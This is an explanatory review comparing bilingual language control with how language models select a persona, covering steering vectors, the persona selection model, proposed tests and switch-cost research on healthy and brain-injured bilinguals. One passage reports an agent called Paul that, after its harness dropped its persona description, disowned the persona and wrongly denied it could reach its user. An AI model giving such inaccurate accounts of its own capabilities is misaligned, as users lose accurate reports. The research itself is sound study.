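# Mechanisms that select a language model's persona or output mode, and how they fail

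## How speakers and models come to use one language or persona at a time

A bilingual speaker knows two languages but uses one for most of any conversation. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write in dozens of languages, in formal and casual styles, and in the voice of almost any character, but it too usually settles into one combination and stays there. A mode is a way of producing output that excludes its alternatives while it is in use, as when a speaker who says "dog" can't say "chien" at the same time. Languages, registers (styles of speech fitted to a situation, such as formal or casual) and personas are all modes. A persona is the character, with its traits and manner, in whose voice a model writes.

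A speaker or model with many languages or personas has to select one at a time. *Assessing the Evidence for Asymmetrical Switch Costs and Reversed Language Dominance Effects* (Gade, Declerck and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a German family in a French bakery. One parent takes the children's orders in German, passes them on in French, and switches back and forth as the children change their minds. Psychologists use the term language control for the processes that let a bilingual use the intended language and keep the other out. Selection can also fail. After some brain injuries, patients change language without meaning to. Language models sometimes finish a French answer in English, or drop the character that their developers gave them. It is an open question whether a model's unwanted change of persona resembles the patients' loss of control or is a reasonable inference from a misleading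 context. Answering it requires some idea of what selects the language or persona in each case.

### How a language model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To continue a text, the program turns each token so far into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts the numbers for a token in the light of the tokens before it, so that the list for "bank" comes out differently after a sentence about rivers than after one about loans. The numbers that the network computes at each layer for each token are the model's activations. (Psychologists also call a word or a language "active", meaning that it is ready for use, which is a different idea.) From the last layer the model computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

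$$p(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The program picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and starts again.

A model's next-token probabilities must add up to one, so whatever raises the scores of French words lowers the probability of English ones, even if nothing in the network suppresses English. Only the text and the activations computed from it carry over from one token to the next, so a model halfway through a French answer has no separate setting that keeps it in French. It works from the request and the French written so far.

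Developers build such a model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, they run it over enormous collections of text and adjust its parameters, the billions of stored numbers that determine what the layers compute, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The text has many authors, and the best prediction depends on who is writing. "The results were" continues differently in a chemistry paper than in a teenager's forum post, so a model that picks up signs of the author predicts better than one that averages over all authors. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a story about two former colleagues, Linda and David, who want the same job. To continue it plausibly, a model needs some representation of what each of them wants and knows. The same is true of a speech by Barack Obama or a quarrel on a web forum,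 which is why a model trained on many authors can write in the voices of many characters.

After pre-training alone, a model only continues documents. Marks and colleagues describe an early way to make such a model act as an assistant, which was to put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request and let the model continue the transcript. Developers now add post-training, in which they adjust the model's parameters on dialogues between a user and an assistant so that helpful and accurate replies become more likely and harmful ones less likely. This produces the model's default persona, the Assistant.

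Deployers and researchers can still change a model's mode after training. Whoever deploys a model can write a system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation that may assign a name, a role or a language. Developers train models to give this prompt more weight than what users type. Researchers can also change the model's activations directly, which they call steering. They replace *h*, the list of numbers at some layer, with *h* + α*v*, where *v* is a chosen direction and α sets the strength. A common way to find *v* is to take the average activations on texts that show a trait and subtract the average on texts that lack it.

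Versions of this technique can change a model's language, register and persona. *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) used as few as 50 sentences to find a small set of dimensions, and manipulating them changed the output language while largely preserving the meaning. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) changed the formality of the output, usually without changing its language. As the steering strength α went from −150 to 100, a formality score fell from 0.548 to 0.245 in languages not used to find the features, and about 90% of the completions stayed in the language they began in. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that steering models away from the Assistant persona made them more likely to identify as something else.

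### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah published their account in February 2026 on the alignment blog of Anthropic, which makes Claude. They claim that a model learns in pre-training to simulate a wide range of characters, including real people, fictional characters, and AI systems from news and novels. They also claim that post-training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and that users mainly interact with it. They say that Andreas and the pseudonymous writer janus put forward versions of this idea in 2022, and that Hubinger, Shanahan, Byrnes and nostalgebraist did so over the following three years.

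*The persona selection model* formally describes the Assistant as a probability distribution over possible characters rather than a single character. Pre-training leaves the model with many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like (helpful, rude, manipulative), and each post-training example raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted it and lowers the probability of the rest. The model still has a distribution after post-training, and the text of a conversation can shift it further. The account therefore does not imply that the Assistant will be consistent in every context or that the model will always stay in character. It also leaves open whether personas explain everything an AI assistant does. Anthropic's shorter summary for general readers, also titled *The persona selection model*, adds that longer and more intensive post-training might make future systems less persona-like.

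An experiment that Marks and colleagues cite suggests that a model's persona can determine which language it uses. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although no training example had shown an assistant doing so.

In the LessWrong discussion of *The persona selection model*, one commenter objected that most of the supporting results could have been explained just as plausibly if they had come out the other way, and asked for surprising predictions made in advance. A reply cited a model that, after training on archaic bird names, answered as if it were the nineteenth century. The commenter granted that this example was harder to explain away. But the objection applies to any explanation based on what a context makes probable,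 because someone looking for a reading of the context that makes an odd output likely can nearly always find one.

### Three explanations of how one mode wins

Suppose a user asks in French how to repair a database. The model explains the first steps in French but writes the last paragraph in English.

In the suppression account, rival modes stay active and a control system suppresses them, which psychologists call "inhibition". This is the most influential view of bilingual speech, mainly because of a model by the psychologist David Green. In that model, as *Differential adaptation of bilingual language control to cognitive load* summarises it, the brain suppresses a competing word in proportion to how active the word is. The account would explain the database answer as follows: English was active from the first line, and the last paragraph switched to it because the suppression had weakened.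 We would expect the switch to be to English because it is the most common language in most models' training text.

In the competition account, the intended mode wins because it gets more support, without any restraint on the others. *Whole-Language and Item-Specific Inhibition in Bilingual Language Switching* describes one such proposal, in which the choice of language is already part of the message the speaker is about to express, and this alone makes the words of that language more active than their translations. An answer in French fails when French has too little support, or when something, perhaps an English product name, adds support for English. Uluslu and Murphy (2026) mention both explanations in *Neurocomputational Mechanisms of Syntactic Transfer in Bilingual Sentence Production* when they discuss learners whose first language intrudes on their second. Either inhibitory control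 is insufficient or the first language has a higher resting level of activation, and a listener would hear the same mistake in both cases.

On the inference account, a system produces whichever mode its context makes most probable. The persona selection model is largely an account of this kind. On this view, a French answer can switch to English even when the selection mechanism is working normally. For example, the answer might quote an English error message and then give a block of code with English comments. If English usually follows such a block in the training text, a model that has learned this will continue in English. The user did not want English, but the error comes from the evidence in the context or from the weight that training gave it.

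People's brains also respond to linguistic context. The University of Connecticut's *Brain Switch* (2025) describes an experiment that recorded bilinguals' brain activity as they heard the sounds "ga" and "ka" during a film. Their brains distinguished the two sounds sharply during an English film and much less during a Spanish one. This looks like inference about which language is in use. But the change appeared in regions that neuroscientists associate with executive control, and the experiment tested hearing, not speaking, so it hardly counts against the other two accounts.

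Inference, suppression and competition overlap as explanations. Inference describes what a system works out, while suppression and competition describe mechanisms, so a network could infer from the context that it should use French and then suppress English to produce it. The explanations differ in the errors they predict. If errors come only from inference, every unwanted shift should occur in a context that makes the new mode likely, and correcting the context should stop it. If control can fail by itself, some shifts should occur even when the context clearly indicates the intended mode and the system still represents it as the one to use.

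That second possibility requires a selector separate from the modes, and two conjectures about how models might work include one. Marks and colleagues consider the possibility, which they call the router view, that post-training creates a simple mechanism for choosing among personas. The forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, quoted by a participant in the LessWrong discussion, similarly separates the circuitry that simulates an author from the circuitry that selects which author to simulate.

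### Five tests

A transcript of the bad output is rarely enough to distinguish these explanations. The five tests below are new as a set, and each adapts a question from research on bilingual speakers.

1. Can selection fail while each mode stays intact? Some multilingual patients with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, alternate between languages involuntarily from one utterance to the next, or combine them within a single utterance. *Executive and Language Control in the Multilingual Brain* gives one explanation: a device that keeps the languages apart has malfunctioned. A patient who had simply lost French would need a different one. For models, *LinguaMap* (2026) makes the separation by scoring whether a response is in the intended language regardless of whether it is correct. Intact modes show that the error is one of selection, though all three accounts can accommodate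 that.

2. Is the rival mode active before the shift? In bilinguals it generally is. Uluslu and Murphy cite eye-tracking studies in which people's gaze went to objects whose names, in the language not in use, sounded like the word they were hearing. Suppression and competition both need an active rival. Inference can do without one, since a single new cue may bring in a mode that had no presence before. In a model every token has some probability above zero, so the test requires a rise over a baseline, in the probabilities or in the activations.

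3. Does leaving a suppressed mode carry an after-effect? If using one language means holding down another, the suppression should linger and make the return harder. Psychologists measure this as a switch cost, the extra time or errors on a trial that changes language compared with one that repeats it. Suppression also implies that returning to the stronger language should cost more, because it needed more holding down. Gade and colleagues pooled 73 studies and found little evidence that this asymmetry is general or robust. Even a plain switch cost is ambiguous, since lingering activation of the previous language could produce it too, as *Effects of Naming Language and Switch Predictability on Switch Costs* explains. A standard language model spends about the same computation on each token, so there the cost would have to appear as errors or lowered probabilities.

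4. Does the shift depend on history or on the latest input? A bilingual's readiness to speak a language depends partly on which one came just before. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) offers a hypothesis that would give personas a comparable dependence: they are stable regions, or basins of attraction, in the space of activations, something like valleys into which a ball rolls back. The same message might then leave one conversation undisturbed and tip another into a new persona. Inference allows for history too, but only as evidence. If earlier turns that carry no information about the right mode still change the outcome, inference has trouble explaining it.

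5. Does acting on the selector alone restore the mode? The British Psychological Society recounts the case of a French-Chinese bilingual who counted aloud while doctors stimulated his brain before surgery. He had reached *sept*, seven, when the current reached his left inferior frontal gyrus, a region near the front of the brain, and he went on in Chinese: *ba, jiu, shi*, or eight, nine, ten. When the stimulation ended he went back to French. He never lost his place in the count, which suggests that the current disturbed the choice of language and little else. With models, steering is the obvious counterpart. A hard enough push will produce almost any behaviour, however, so a recovery means most when the intervention is small and leaves the rest of the output alone.

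### What researchers have tried on personas

No published study appears to have tested an account of bilingual language control on the personas of language models, though researchers have compared bilingual people with multilingual models. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) likens restricting a model to one language to telling a bilingual person to answer in one. The restriction works by blocking tokens of the other language, so the experimenters select the language, and the method doesn't show how the model itself keeps languages apart. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) trained models on one language after another using methods from psycholinguistics, but it studied how the structure of one language affects the learning of another. Uluslu and Murphy warn against confusing this influence with language control.

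Personas may rely on separate parts of a model, which would make it easier for selection to fail while each persona stayed intact. *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (2026) found that inputs typical of different personas produce consistently different patterns of activity across neurons. Its method extracted a working subnetwork for each persona from a single model by pruning away the other parameters, without further training. The study did not examine how the model selects among them.

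*CogBattery* (2026) gave models tests that psychologists use to measure cognitive control in people, though none involved personas. In the Stroop task, a person must name the colour a word is printed in, even when the word names a different colour. Such conflicts reduced human accuracy from 97.6% to 92.5%. They reduced the accuracy of models, which did a text version, from 92.6% to 55.5%, and the models answered with the word on 37.6% of conflicting trials. The gap between models and people was smaller for models with at least 27 billion parameters. On a go/no-go task, which requires withholding a response to certain signals, people wrongly responded 21.4% of the time, while none of the nine larger models ever did. It would therefore be rash to assume that models have one general ability to inhibit responses, whether strong or weak, and that it governs personas.

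Jia, Jia and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing for an after-effect in *Modeling Complex Behaviors*. They prompted Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small vision-language model, to adopt a personality, let it converse for several turns, and then added a prompt for a different personality. The first personality continued to influence the model's behaviour. But the old prompt and turns were still in the context as evidence about who was speaking, so some persistence would be expected if the model infers its persona from context. A sharper test would compare switching back to a persona the model had been suppressing with switching to one that had never come up.

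The most informative study, Fraile Navarro's *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026), investigated a failure in an always-on agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In February 2026, after a series of "heartbeats" (automated prompts that wake an agent to check for work), the agent stopped answering as Paul. It referred to Paul as somebody else and denied that it could reach its user on the messaging service Discord. Fraile Navarro first suspected that repeated heartbeats had displaced the persona. But the failure did not recur in 46 attempts that kept the persona in the system prompt throughout, including a word-for-word replay of the incident. The cause was in the harness, the software that runs the model as an agent. It sent Paul's description when a session began but omitted it whenever the session resumed, although the conversation history remained.

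Fraile Navarro then varied whether the description was present on every turn or only the first. None of the 20 sessions with it on every turn failed, compared with 37 of the 40 with it only on the first. In the latter group, raising the number of heartbeats from 1 to 15 did not make failure more likely. Restoring the description for the turn under test prevented the failure in all 10 sessions where this was tried. The model could therefore still write as Paul, and an intervention outside the conversation history was enough to restore the persona.

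The system prompt is evidence about who is speaking, as well as a possible selector, so removing Paul's description removed some of that evidence. With the description gone, the harness's own instructions at the top, and an impersonal automated check (the "heartbeat") as the latest exchange, a generic assistant was a reasonable guess at the speaker. Consistent with this, when a conversation with a human that contained many signs of the persona replaced the heartbeat, the agent treated Paul as someone else in 0 of 20 sessions, even without the description. As Fraile Navarro notes, the two kinds of exchange differed in content as well as in being automated, so it is unclear which difference mattered. All of these results come from one model in one harness.

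The study also found that a persona can seem to return when it has not. In the original incident, the user contradicted the agent, and it resumed normal conversation. The same correction restored ordinary behaviour in 13 of 37 affected sessions. Fraile Navarro also asked recovered agents, from the original runs and a larger replication, who was speaking. Only 1 of 18 answered primarily as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had kept the description. The other 17 recovered agents answered as Claude, and some treated "Paul" as a label. A reader judging the transcripts by manner alone would have counted all 18 as fully recovered. The experiments examined only what the agents wrote, not their activations, so they cannot show whether the generic assistant was already active while Paul was still answering.

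## Healthy bilinguals who switch languages on cue

Psychologists study language control mostly by having healthy bilinguals switch languages on cue and timing their responses. Koch, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) ran a typical experiment of this kind in *Persistence of situational language balance in bilingual switching*, with 50 native German speakers who knew English well. German or British flags appeared on a screen, and a simple drawing followed 300 milliseconds later. Participants named the drawing as fast as possible in the language the flags indicated, and a microphone recorded when they began the word. Some blocks of trials used one language, while mixed blocks switched between the two unpredictably.

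The switch cost is the average time on switch trials minus the average time on repeat trials. Researchers usually compute it separately for each language, grouping switch trials by the language the speaker switches into. In *Differential adaptation of bilingual language control to cognitive load*, 78 Chinese-English bilinguals took 1,041 ms on average to name a picture in Chinese just after speaking English, and 939 ms when the previous word had also been Chinese. For English, the times were 915 and 828 ms.

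$$\text{cost into Chinese} = 1041 - 939 = 102\ \text{ms}$$

$$\text{cost into English} = 915 - 828 = 87\ \text{ms}$$

*Whole-Language and Item-Specific Inhibition in Bilingual Language Switching* points out that part of this cost may have nothing to do with suppression or lingering activation, since people also need time to read the new cue and update their goal. Oddly, the same figures show that these participants were more than 100 ms slower in Chinese, their first language, than in English, even on repeat trials.

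### Green's inhibitory control model

Green's inhibitory control model (1998) treats speaking as an action like any other. Samuel (2016), in *Do bilinguals inhibit one language to speak another?*, explains it with a Spanish-English bilingual whose goal is to name a dog in English. A component called the conceptualiser supplies the concept of a dog, which belongs to neither language. Another component, the supervisory attentional system, selects between task schemas, which are routines for actions such as "name this in English" or "name this in Spanish". To meet the speaker's goal, it makes the English schema more active than the Spanish one.

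Meanwhile the concept activates the words for it in both languages, "dog" and "perro". These are lemmas, mental entries that hold a word's meaning and grammar but not its sound. Each lemma carries a tag for its language, and the English schema uses these tags to suppress the Spanish lemmas. Green calls this suppression reactive because it begins only after a competing lemma has become active, and it is stronger the more active that lemma is. That leaves "dog" as the most active lemma, and the speaker then retrieves its sounds.

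The model predicts that switching back to the stronger language is harder than switching to the weaker one. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that a speaker's Spanish is stronger than their English, that seeing a dog gives "perro" 10 units of activation and "dog" 6, and that suppression removes half of the competing word's activation. Naming the animal in English then removes 5 units from "perro", while naming it in Spanish removes only 3 from "dog". If suppression takes time to wear off, the speaker has more of it to overcome when switching back to Spanish. The prediction assumes that suppression increases with the competing word's activation and that it continues after the speaker has said the intended word.

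### Does returning to the stronger language cost more?

Meuter and Allport (1999), in *Bilingual language switching in naming*, tested the prediction by having bilinguals name numerals in their first or second language in an unpredictable order. Participants were slower on switch trials, and they slowed more when switching into their stronger language than into their weaker one. The prediction was surprising because people normally find their stronger language easier, and the asymmetry became the best-known evidence for suppression.

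Timmer, Wolna and colleagues (2025) reproduced the same pattern and then reversed it in *Language context flexibly modulates language control mechanisms*. They tested 77 native Polish speakers who had learned English later. In one session, two-thirds of the trials required Polish, and switching into Polish slowed responses by 91 ms, compared with 34 ms for switching into English. In the other session, two-thirds of the trials required English, and the same people lost more time switching into English. Their command of the two languages was the same in both sessions, so it can't explain the change. Expectation can't easily explain it either, since people who expect English should find it easier to switch into.

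Gade and colleagues based their doubts about the asymmetry on 239 separate conditions. Switching slowed responses by an average of 66 ms in the stronger language and 53 ms in the weaker, but the results varied so much that the true difference could be zero. Some learners with a clearly stronger native language slow down equally in both directions, as do some highly proficient bilinguals when they switch between their dominant language and a much weaker third one. Koch and colleagues' German speakers lost more time switching into English (54 ms) than into German (39 ms), and *The influence of prediction on bilingual language production* (2025) reports the same reversal in two experiments.

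Defenders of suppression can explain the reversals by proposing that perhaps people suppress their stronger language throughout a mixed block. The weaker language would then be temporarily more active and need more suppression from trial to trial. This would link the general slowing of the stronger language to its switch cost, but Gade and colleagues found only a small, non-significant correlation between the two across conditions. Also, if suppression is compatible with a larger, an equal or a smaller switch cost in the stronger language, then none of these results is evidence for it.

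Using three languages allows a better test of whether people suppress a language when they switch away from it. Suppose one person names pictures in German, English and German again, and another in French, English and German. Both finish by switching from English into German, but the first person used German two trials earlier. That person should be slower if leaving German meant suppressing it, and faster if only activation lingers. Gade and colleagues describe reports of a slower return, which they regard as a possible index of lasting inhibition, but they left such studies out of their meta-analysis because there were so few. Researchers could make the same comparison with three personas in a language model.

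### Slowing of the stronger language

The Chinese speakers' slow Chinese is an example of reversed language dominance. In mixed blocks, bilinguals often become slower in their stronger language than in their weaker one, even on trials where they haven't just switched. Koch and colleagues' participants took 1,052 ms in German and 999 ms in English. The usual explanation is proactive control, in which speakers suppress the stronger language in advance and keep it suppressed, instead of suppressing each rival word as it becomes active. On this account, they are trying to make the two languages equally available but suppress the stronger one too much.

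Gade and colleagues concluded in 2021 that this effect was no more robust than the asymmetry. In a *Correction* (2021), Gade, Declerck and colleagues then acknowledged that it had appeared in one of their analyses, of cued switching with little time to prepare. Goldrick and Gollan, in *Inhibitory control of the dominant language* (2023), objected mainly that without a single-language block, nobody can tell which language a group is faster in to begin with, or how much of that advantage mixing removes. They checked the 41 sets of results that included both single-language and mixed blocks, corrected errors in 10 of them, and reanalysed the data. In the reanalysis, people were faster in the stronger language when they used only one language (793 ms against 832 ms) and slower in it when they mixed the two (911 ms against 886 ms).

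This reanalysis is persuasive about the baseline but less so about the size of the effect. The change was distinguishable from zero when response times were put on a logarithmic scale, a sensible choice for data with a long tail of slow responses, but not when raw times were used. In nearly a third of the conditions, the supposedly stronger language had no advantage even when people spoke only that language. Like Gade and colleagues, Goldrick and Gollan found no sign of the switch-cost asymmetry.

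Bilinguals also differ in how far their language dominance reverses. *Which bilinguals reverse language dominance and why?*, a study of more than 400 bilinguals, found larger reversals in those whose two languages were more evenly matched. These speakers may not suppress their dominant language more, because a small change is enough to reverse a small advantage. Goldrick and Gollan report that the dominant language's advantage shrinks more in less balanced speakers, as we'd expect if a stronger language needs more suppression.

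If speakers suppress a language, the suppression might continue after they no longer need it. Koch and colleagues tested this by placing single-language blocks before and after the mixed ones. In the first block of the experiment, participants who began in German and participants who began in English were about equally fast (940 and 946 ms). In the first block after the mixed ones, participants took 962 ms to name pictures in German and 887 ms in English, even though those using German no longer needed English. The difference was gone after one block of 40 pictures. It lasted longer in Timmer and colleagues' experiment. After the mostly Polish session, participants were still slower in Polish in the second single-language block (923 ms against 815 ms), which followed a first block of 72 pictures.

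The inference account does not easily explain this after-effect. A speaker in a German-only block has no reason to keep English ready, unless the earlier mixed blocks count as evidence that English may return. The effect also seems to apply to the language as a whole. Koch and colleagues cite an experiment by Degani and colleagues in which briefly using the second language impaired later naming in the first. The impairment extended to pictures that participants had not seen before, which lingering suppression of particular words could not explain.

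Even so, slow German and fast English could mean that people suppressed German or boosted English. Declerck's *What about proactive language control?* (2020) mentions a third option, in which speakers change how readily they accept a word from each language. Goldrick and Gollan regard this as a form of suppression, since raising a unit's threshold in a simple neural network has the same effect as feeding it a constant negative signal. They also argue against boosting, because people who could strengthen their weaker language at will would also do so when speaking it alone, when it would help. But people don't do this. Before any mixing, Timmer and colleagues' participants took 1,197 ms to name pictures in English, their weaker language, and 951 ms in Polish.

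But perhaps frequent switching triggers the boost automatically, and speakers cannot produce it at will in a single-language block. Recent work has not settled the matter. *Differential adaptation of bilingual language control to cognitive load*, published in September 2026, still treats suppression as the primary explanation, while Koch and colleagues think both processes probably contributed to their results. A researcher could not distinguish suppression from boosting in a language model's output, because lowering the score of every English token by a fixed amount gives exactly the same probabilities as raising every other token's score by that amount. The researcher would have to look inside the network.

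### Switching by choice

Two bilingual friends who share the same languages can switch whenever they like, and no cue tells them to. Green and Abutalebi revised the theory in 2013 to take account of such differences. Their adaptive control hypothesis distinguishes eight control processes:

- goal maintenance, or keeping the intended language in mind
- conflict monitoring, or noticing when the other language competes
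- interference suppression, or keeping that competition down
- salient cue detection, such as noticing that someone who speaks only English has joined the conversation
- selective response inhibition, or stopping a word that is about to come out
- task disengagement, or leaving the current language
- task engagement, or starting the next one
- opportunistic planning, or using whichever words come to mind first

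How much a speaker needs each control process depends on the situation. In a single-language context, such as an office where everyone speaks English, the speaker has to suppress interference but rarely has to switch languages. A dual-language context, where the speaker uses different languages with different people, demands the most control, because the speaker must also watch for cues and stop unwanted responses. In dense code-switching, speakers combine languages within a sentence, so they draw on both together and have little to suppress.

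Experiments broadly support the ranking. In *Language control adapts to the immediate but not to the overall language environment*, Coumel, Liu and colleagues gave Mandarin-English bilinguals three tasks: naming pictures on cue, naming them in a language of their choice, and understanding spoken words. Switching slowed people most in cued naming. Only cued naming also had a mixing cost, meaning that people were slower in a mixed-language block than in a single-language block, even on trials where they repeated the language. One group moved from China to the United Kingdom between two rounds of testing seven months apart, and the researchers found no evidence that the move changed the group's language control. So control seems to adjust to the immediate task much more than to the speaker's overall language environment.

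The Chinese-English bilinguals whose times appear above also did a voluntary version of the task. Their switch costs fell to 48 ms for switching into Chinese and 39 ms for English, about half the costs of switching on cue. Blanco-Elorrieta and Pylkkänen (2017) reported that Arabic-English bilinguals had no measurable switch cost when they were free to choose. If that held generally, the switch cost would mostly measure the effort of obeying an arbitrary signal and would be weak evidence about how people keep their languages apart in conversation.

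According to Coumel and colleagues' review, most voluntary experiments do find that switching slows people down. The slowdown typically disappears only when there is very little competition between the languages, for instance when one has no common word for the pictured object. Free choice also has an advantage over cued switching that is unrelated to switching itself. A person who can't think of the English word for a picture can name it in Chinese, so the hard English words drop out of the voluntary condition but stay in the cued one. This is probably why some people are even faster when they may use both languages than when they must stick to one.

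Dividing attention affected cued and voluntary switching differently. When the Chinese-English bilinguals also had to listen for a particular tone, their cued naming on repeat trials slowed by 96 ms in Chinese, their stronger language, and 53 ms in English. Chinese should have become relatively easier if distraction simply weakened the restraint on it. The researchers concluded that people under load suppress the stronger language more firmly in advance because this is safer than handling each conflict as it arises. In voluntary naming, the bilinguals switched slightly less often under load.

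### The case for a single selection mechanism

Blanco-Elorrieta and Caramazza (2021) question the need for a special control system, arguing that bilinguals select words by the same mechanism as monolinguals. A monolingual has to choose between "dog" and "puppy", and nobody supposes that this requires a device for suppressing all the "puppy"-like words. This is a strong form of the competition account, in which unselected words do not hinder the selected one.

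Several older experiments fit this account well. Costa and Caramazza (1999), whose work Samuel describes, asked bilinguals to name pictures with a distracting word printed across them. People named a picture of a table faster when it had the Spanish "mesa" printed on it. If words from the two languages competed, the translation should have slowed them the most, since it also fits the picture. Words that sound alike in both languages, such as "guitar" and "guitarra", are also quicker to name, even when people use only one language. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *An interplay of inhibitory and facilitative mechanisms during language control*, found a similar effect with letter names. Chinese students of English and German were faster with letters like "n", which has nearly the same name in both languages, than with letters like "j", which doesn't. They were still slower when they switched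 languages, and the researchers concluded that the languages both help and hinder each other.

Finkbeiner and colleagues (2006) tested whether suppression of the stronger language explains the asymmetry in switch costs. When bilinguals named numerals in either language, switching slowed them more in the stronger one, as usual. But switching did not slow them when they went from a numeral in the weaker language to a picture, which they always named in the stronger language. If they had suppressed the whole stronger language, they should have named the pictures more slowly too. Another experiment found an asymmetry entirely within English. Switching slowed the naming of words that come to mind quickly, such as "dog", more than slower ones, such as "puppy". Finkbeiner and colleagues suggested that on a switch trial an answer can come to mind so quickly that the speaker at first rejects it and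 has to produce it again.

Goldrick and Gollan reply that this explains too little. A check on fast answers could cancel the stronger language's head start, but that doesn't explain why the check would take longer than the head start, or why it would happen on repeat trials, where nothing about the answer is suspicious. They also point out that Blanco-Elorrieta and Caramazza did not discuss reversed dominance. The dispute therefore looks different for the two effects. The switch-cost asymmetry is unreliable and has good explanations without suppression, whereas the slowing of the stronger language is more reliable and harder to explain if rival words never interfere. A competition account that allows a lasting boost to the weaker language could still explain it.

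### Registers and dialects

If one mechanism handles all such choices, people should also slow down when they switch between styles of a single language. Kirk and colleagues (2018) tested this with Germans who sometimes used Öcher Platt, the dialect of Aachen, and Scots who sometimes used the dialect of Dundee. Both groups were slower when they switched between dialect and standard language, by about the same amount in each direction. English speakers who had learned the Dundee words for the experiment slowed down more when switching to standard English than to dialect, much as Meuter and Allport's bilinguals slowed down more when switching to their stronger language.

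Declerck and colleagues (2020) compared switching between formal and informal French with switching between French and English. People who lost more time on one kind of switch tended to lose more on the other. This suggests that both kinds of switching use some of the same control processes, and therefore that we can learn something about styles from results about languages. But the correlation could also arise because some people are slow to act on any cue. The experiments also do not favour Green over his critics, who expect choices within a language to work like choices between languages.

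It is more doubtful that the same control governs actions outside language. In Green's model it does, because the supervisory system is general. But Samuel describes a study by Calabria and colleagues in which switching languages slowed bilinguals equally in both directions, while switching between sorting objects by colour and by shape slowed them more in one direction than the other. Several attempts to replicate a bilingual advantage on non-linguistic tests of inhibition have also failed.

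### Intrusions and repairs

In picture naming, even slow answers are usually in the right language. About 1% of responses in Timmer and colleagues' experiment were in the wrong one. To collect more errors, Goldrick and Gollan had 48 Spanish-English bilinguals read aloud paragraphs of roughly 107 words that changed language about 27 times. The participants had grown up with Spanish but were better at English after years of schooling in it. They produced 607 intrusions (words spoken in the wrong language), from 2 to 37 per person.

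An intrusion in this task is nearly always a translation. The reader sees "that" and says "que", or sees "he" and says "el". The meaning is right and only the language is wrong, as it should be if selection fails while both languages are intact. Readers made these errors on 1.97% of the words where the text changed language and on 0.32% of the others. The errors were mostly on function words, small grammatical words such as "but" and "of", and hardly ever on Spanish nouns, verbs or adjectives. Goldrick and Gollan suggest that function words depend heavily on the grammar of the sentence, which at a switch point still belongs to the other language.

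Most people replaced English words with Spanish ones more often than the reverse, even though English was their better language. They could read it faster and name more pictures in it. This is reversed dominance in reading aloud. To check whether reading mostly Spanish text caused it, Goldrick and Gollan used some paragraphs written mainly in English and others mainly in Spanish. At the switch points, English words had more errors in both kinds of paragraph. Away from the switch points, the difference was clear only in the mostly Spanish paragraphs.

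The errors also offer evidence about how readers infer which language to use. In earlier eye-tracking studies, readers usually made an intrusion while looking straight at the word they were getting wrong, so they had the best possible evidence of its language. The surrounding text may still have outweighed that evidence. A reader who has just seen several Spanish words has some reason to expect another, which would explain why most intrusions happen where the language changes. It would not explain why readers get English words wrong more often than Spanish ones in matching positions. That difference seems to require suppression of English or a boost to Spanish.

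Readers made 607 full intrusions and 202 partial ones, in which they started or said the wrong word and then corrected it, so they repaired about a quarter of the total. They were less likely to repair function words, and looking at them for longer didn't help, which suggests that speakers monitor these words poorly as they speak. In another 152 errors, they chose the right word but pronounced it with the other language's accent, so control can fail at pronunciation even after it succeeds at word selection.

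The monitoring sometimes went wrong. In 14 cases, a reader said the correct word and then "corrected" it into the other language. For example, when the text had the Spanish "de", the reader said "de" and then "of".

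## Patients who cannot keep to one language

Healthy bilinguals sometimes say a word in the wrong language, but they can keep to one language for a whole conversation. Some people lose this ability after a brain injury. Researchers use the term pathological switching when a patient alternates between languages from one utterance to the next, and pathological mixing when the patient combines them within a single utterance. Bilingual friends do both for convenience, so either is pathological only when the speaker cannot help it.

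Observers can't easily tell whether a patient can control their language switching. Fyndanis and Lehtonen (2022), in *Pathological Language-Switching/Mixing and Its Relationship to Domain-General Cognitive Control*, suggest checking whether the listener understands the other language. A patient who switches to a shared language may be trying to get a message across, but speaking German to someone who knows only French doesn't help them communicate. Of the eleven studies they reviewed, five included switching or mixing with listeners who didn't understand the other language, five probably did not, and one was unclear.

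### Switching without aphasia

In 2000, Fabbro, Skrap and Aglioti described an Italian engineer whose first language was Friulian, a regional language of north-eastern Italy, and whose second was Italian. A tumour had damaged his left frontal lobe, including the left anterior cingulate, a region on the lobe's inner surface, and slightly affected the same region on the right. The examiner asked him to speak only Italian in one session and only Friulian in the next, but he kept alternating between them. He did not mix languages within a sentence and had no other language impairment, so he did not have aphasia. His intelligence, attention, movement and memory were normal on testing, but he showed "verbal disinhibition", which presumably means he had trouble holding back speech.

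He knew which language he was supposed to use, and he often commented on his switches or apologised for them. The examiner spoke both languages, so switching did no harm in those sessions. But the patient also spoke Friulian to hospital staff in Trieste who didn't understand it, and Cargnelutti, Tomasino and Fabbro write in *Acquired Language Disorders in Bilinguals* that he knew they didn't. The inference account doesn't easily explain this patient, because he had worked out which language the situation required, could say so, and still spoke the other one.

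*Theta burst stimulation of dorsolateral prefrontal cortex modulates pathological language switching* (Nardone, De Blasi and colleagues, 2011) describes a similar patient, a 65-year-old man from South Tyrol who grew up speaking German and learned Italian from the age of six. A stroke damaged his left middle frontal gyrus, a strip of the frontal lobe's outer surface. His speech was slurred, but he had no aphasia and translated without error in both directions. When he was supposed to speak German, 58% of his utterances were in German, 39% were in Italian and 3% mixed the two. When he was supposed to speak Italian, 56% were in Italian and 40% were in German. Eight healthy bilinguals used the right language about 98% of the time. He too apologised for switching. Four weeks after the stroke, the switching had stopped.

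### Three languages in one sentence

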